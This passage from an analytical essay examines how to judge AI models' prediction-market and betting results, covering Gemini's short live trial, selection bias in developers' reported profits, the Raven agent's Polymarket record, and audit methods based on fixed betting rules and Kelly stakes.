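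A second example concerned the US oil reserve. The government had announced a large sale, but the official measurement would come too early to include it. Gemini identified this, and its trades earned $45.65. They took place in late March, before the stated April and May trial, which suggests that Gu and colleagues did some live trading outside the 26 days. Readers would need the results of all the live trading to judge whether the published month was typical.

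Gu and colleagues also excluded a market on which AI model would rank first at the end of April, because its rules didn't name the ranking. The reason is sensible, but they list this exclusion separately from the rules they set in advance. In a $200 account, leaving out one losing position after the fact could noticeably improve the return.

The score gap accounts for 72 points of the return, and the squared disagreement between Gemini's probabilities and market prices accounts for only 8. Taken at face value, this gives a slope on disagreement, β, of about 4.9, so prices or outcomes moved nearly five times as far as Gemini's probabilities implied. The best forecasters in Gu and colleagues' larger simulation had a β between 0.72 and 0.87. With those values, disagreements as large as Gemini's would have earned about 12% to 14%. Because the trading was live, Gemini could not have seen the outcomes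 in advance, so most of the difference was probably luck.

The daily returns are also too noisy to establish an advantage. Gu and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its standard deviation, scaled to a full year) of 3.35. Over 26 days, that means the average daily return was about 0.9 standard errors above zero. Their 90% interval for the ratio, from 0.90 to 6.12, excludes zero, perhaps because much of the variation came from large gains. Grok 4.20's account had also looked good after nearly the same length of time.

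The trial shows that a program can place such bets on a real exchange. Sellers filled only 60% of the orders, even for a $200 account, which gives some idea of how many bets are available. The unfilled orders might have been the best ones, because a seller is less willing to trade at the old price when good news for the buyer has just come out. Gu and colleagues describe the trial as a feasibility test and say it can't establish a reliable trading advantage.

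### Profits that developers report

Developers have more reason to publicize a trading system that makes money than one that loses it. Suppose 50 teams each make 20 even-money bets with no useful information. About three of them will win at least 14 bets and earn a return of 40% or more. If only those three announce their results, a reader will see three successful systems and none of the other 47. A start-up founder's claim to have made money from AI forecasts has the same weakness, even if the founder is telling the truth.

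Wang and colleagues link to the public Polymarket profile of their agent, Raven, which shows a profit of $53.92 on 20 predictions. That would be about 5% of the roughly $1,000 bankroll they describe. The profile is better evidence than a claim alone because it can show that the trades happened, but 20 predictions are too few to show much about skill, and the agent still had seven positions open. The forecasts in Raven's main archive were also worse than answering 50% every time, so a profit from the agent wouldn't show that its probabilities were good.

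An audit of a forecasting firm would need to cover all deposits, withdrawals and fees, and every account the firm had opened, including those it closed after losses. It would also need the probabilities the firm's models gave before each trade. Without them, an auditor could not rule out that a verified profit came from good execution or from the spread, as much of the automated traders' profit on Polymarket did.

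### When a loss counts against the forecasts

When a model loses money on its own bets, an auditor can apply a fixed betting rule to the probabilities it gave before each bet. If the rule would also have lost money over many independent bets, the loss counts against the probabilities. If the rule would have made money, the fault is in the model's betting. The auditor should include questions the model chose to skip, because the model is likely to have made its worst mistakes on the ones it bet on.

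A loss about as large as the bookmaker's margin suggests that the model's probabilities added little information to the odds, but not that they were unreasonable. Only a loss well beyond the costs of betting suggests that the model tended to depart from the market's probabilities in the wrong direction, and only if its stakes were small and equal. Otherwise, overbetting could have caused the loss.

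An auditor can also work backwards from a stake to the probability that would justify it. For a quarter-Kelly bettor, that probability is q + 4f(1 − q), where q is the probability implied by the odds and f is the share of the bankroll staked. Opus bet 7.7% of its bankroll on Burnley at an implied probability of 12.5%, so the formula gives about 40%, which matches its program's forecast. A model that gave Burnley a 20% chance and made the same bet would have staked too much by its own estimate, whether or not Burnley won.

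When the model writes a program to make the forecasts, the auditor should also ask the model for its own probability. A loss counts against the model's beliefs only if that number was wrong too. For the match it remembered, GPT-5.4 would presumably have put the probability of a City win close to 100%, whatever its program calculated.

Zhang and colleagues may already have the material for such an audit. They told the models to calculate a probability before betting on an outcome, and they saved the reasoning behind every trade. Extracting those probabilities and betting on them by a fixed rule would show how much of the $14,400 the models lost through bad forecasts and how much through bad trading.
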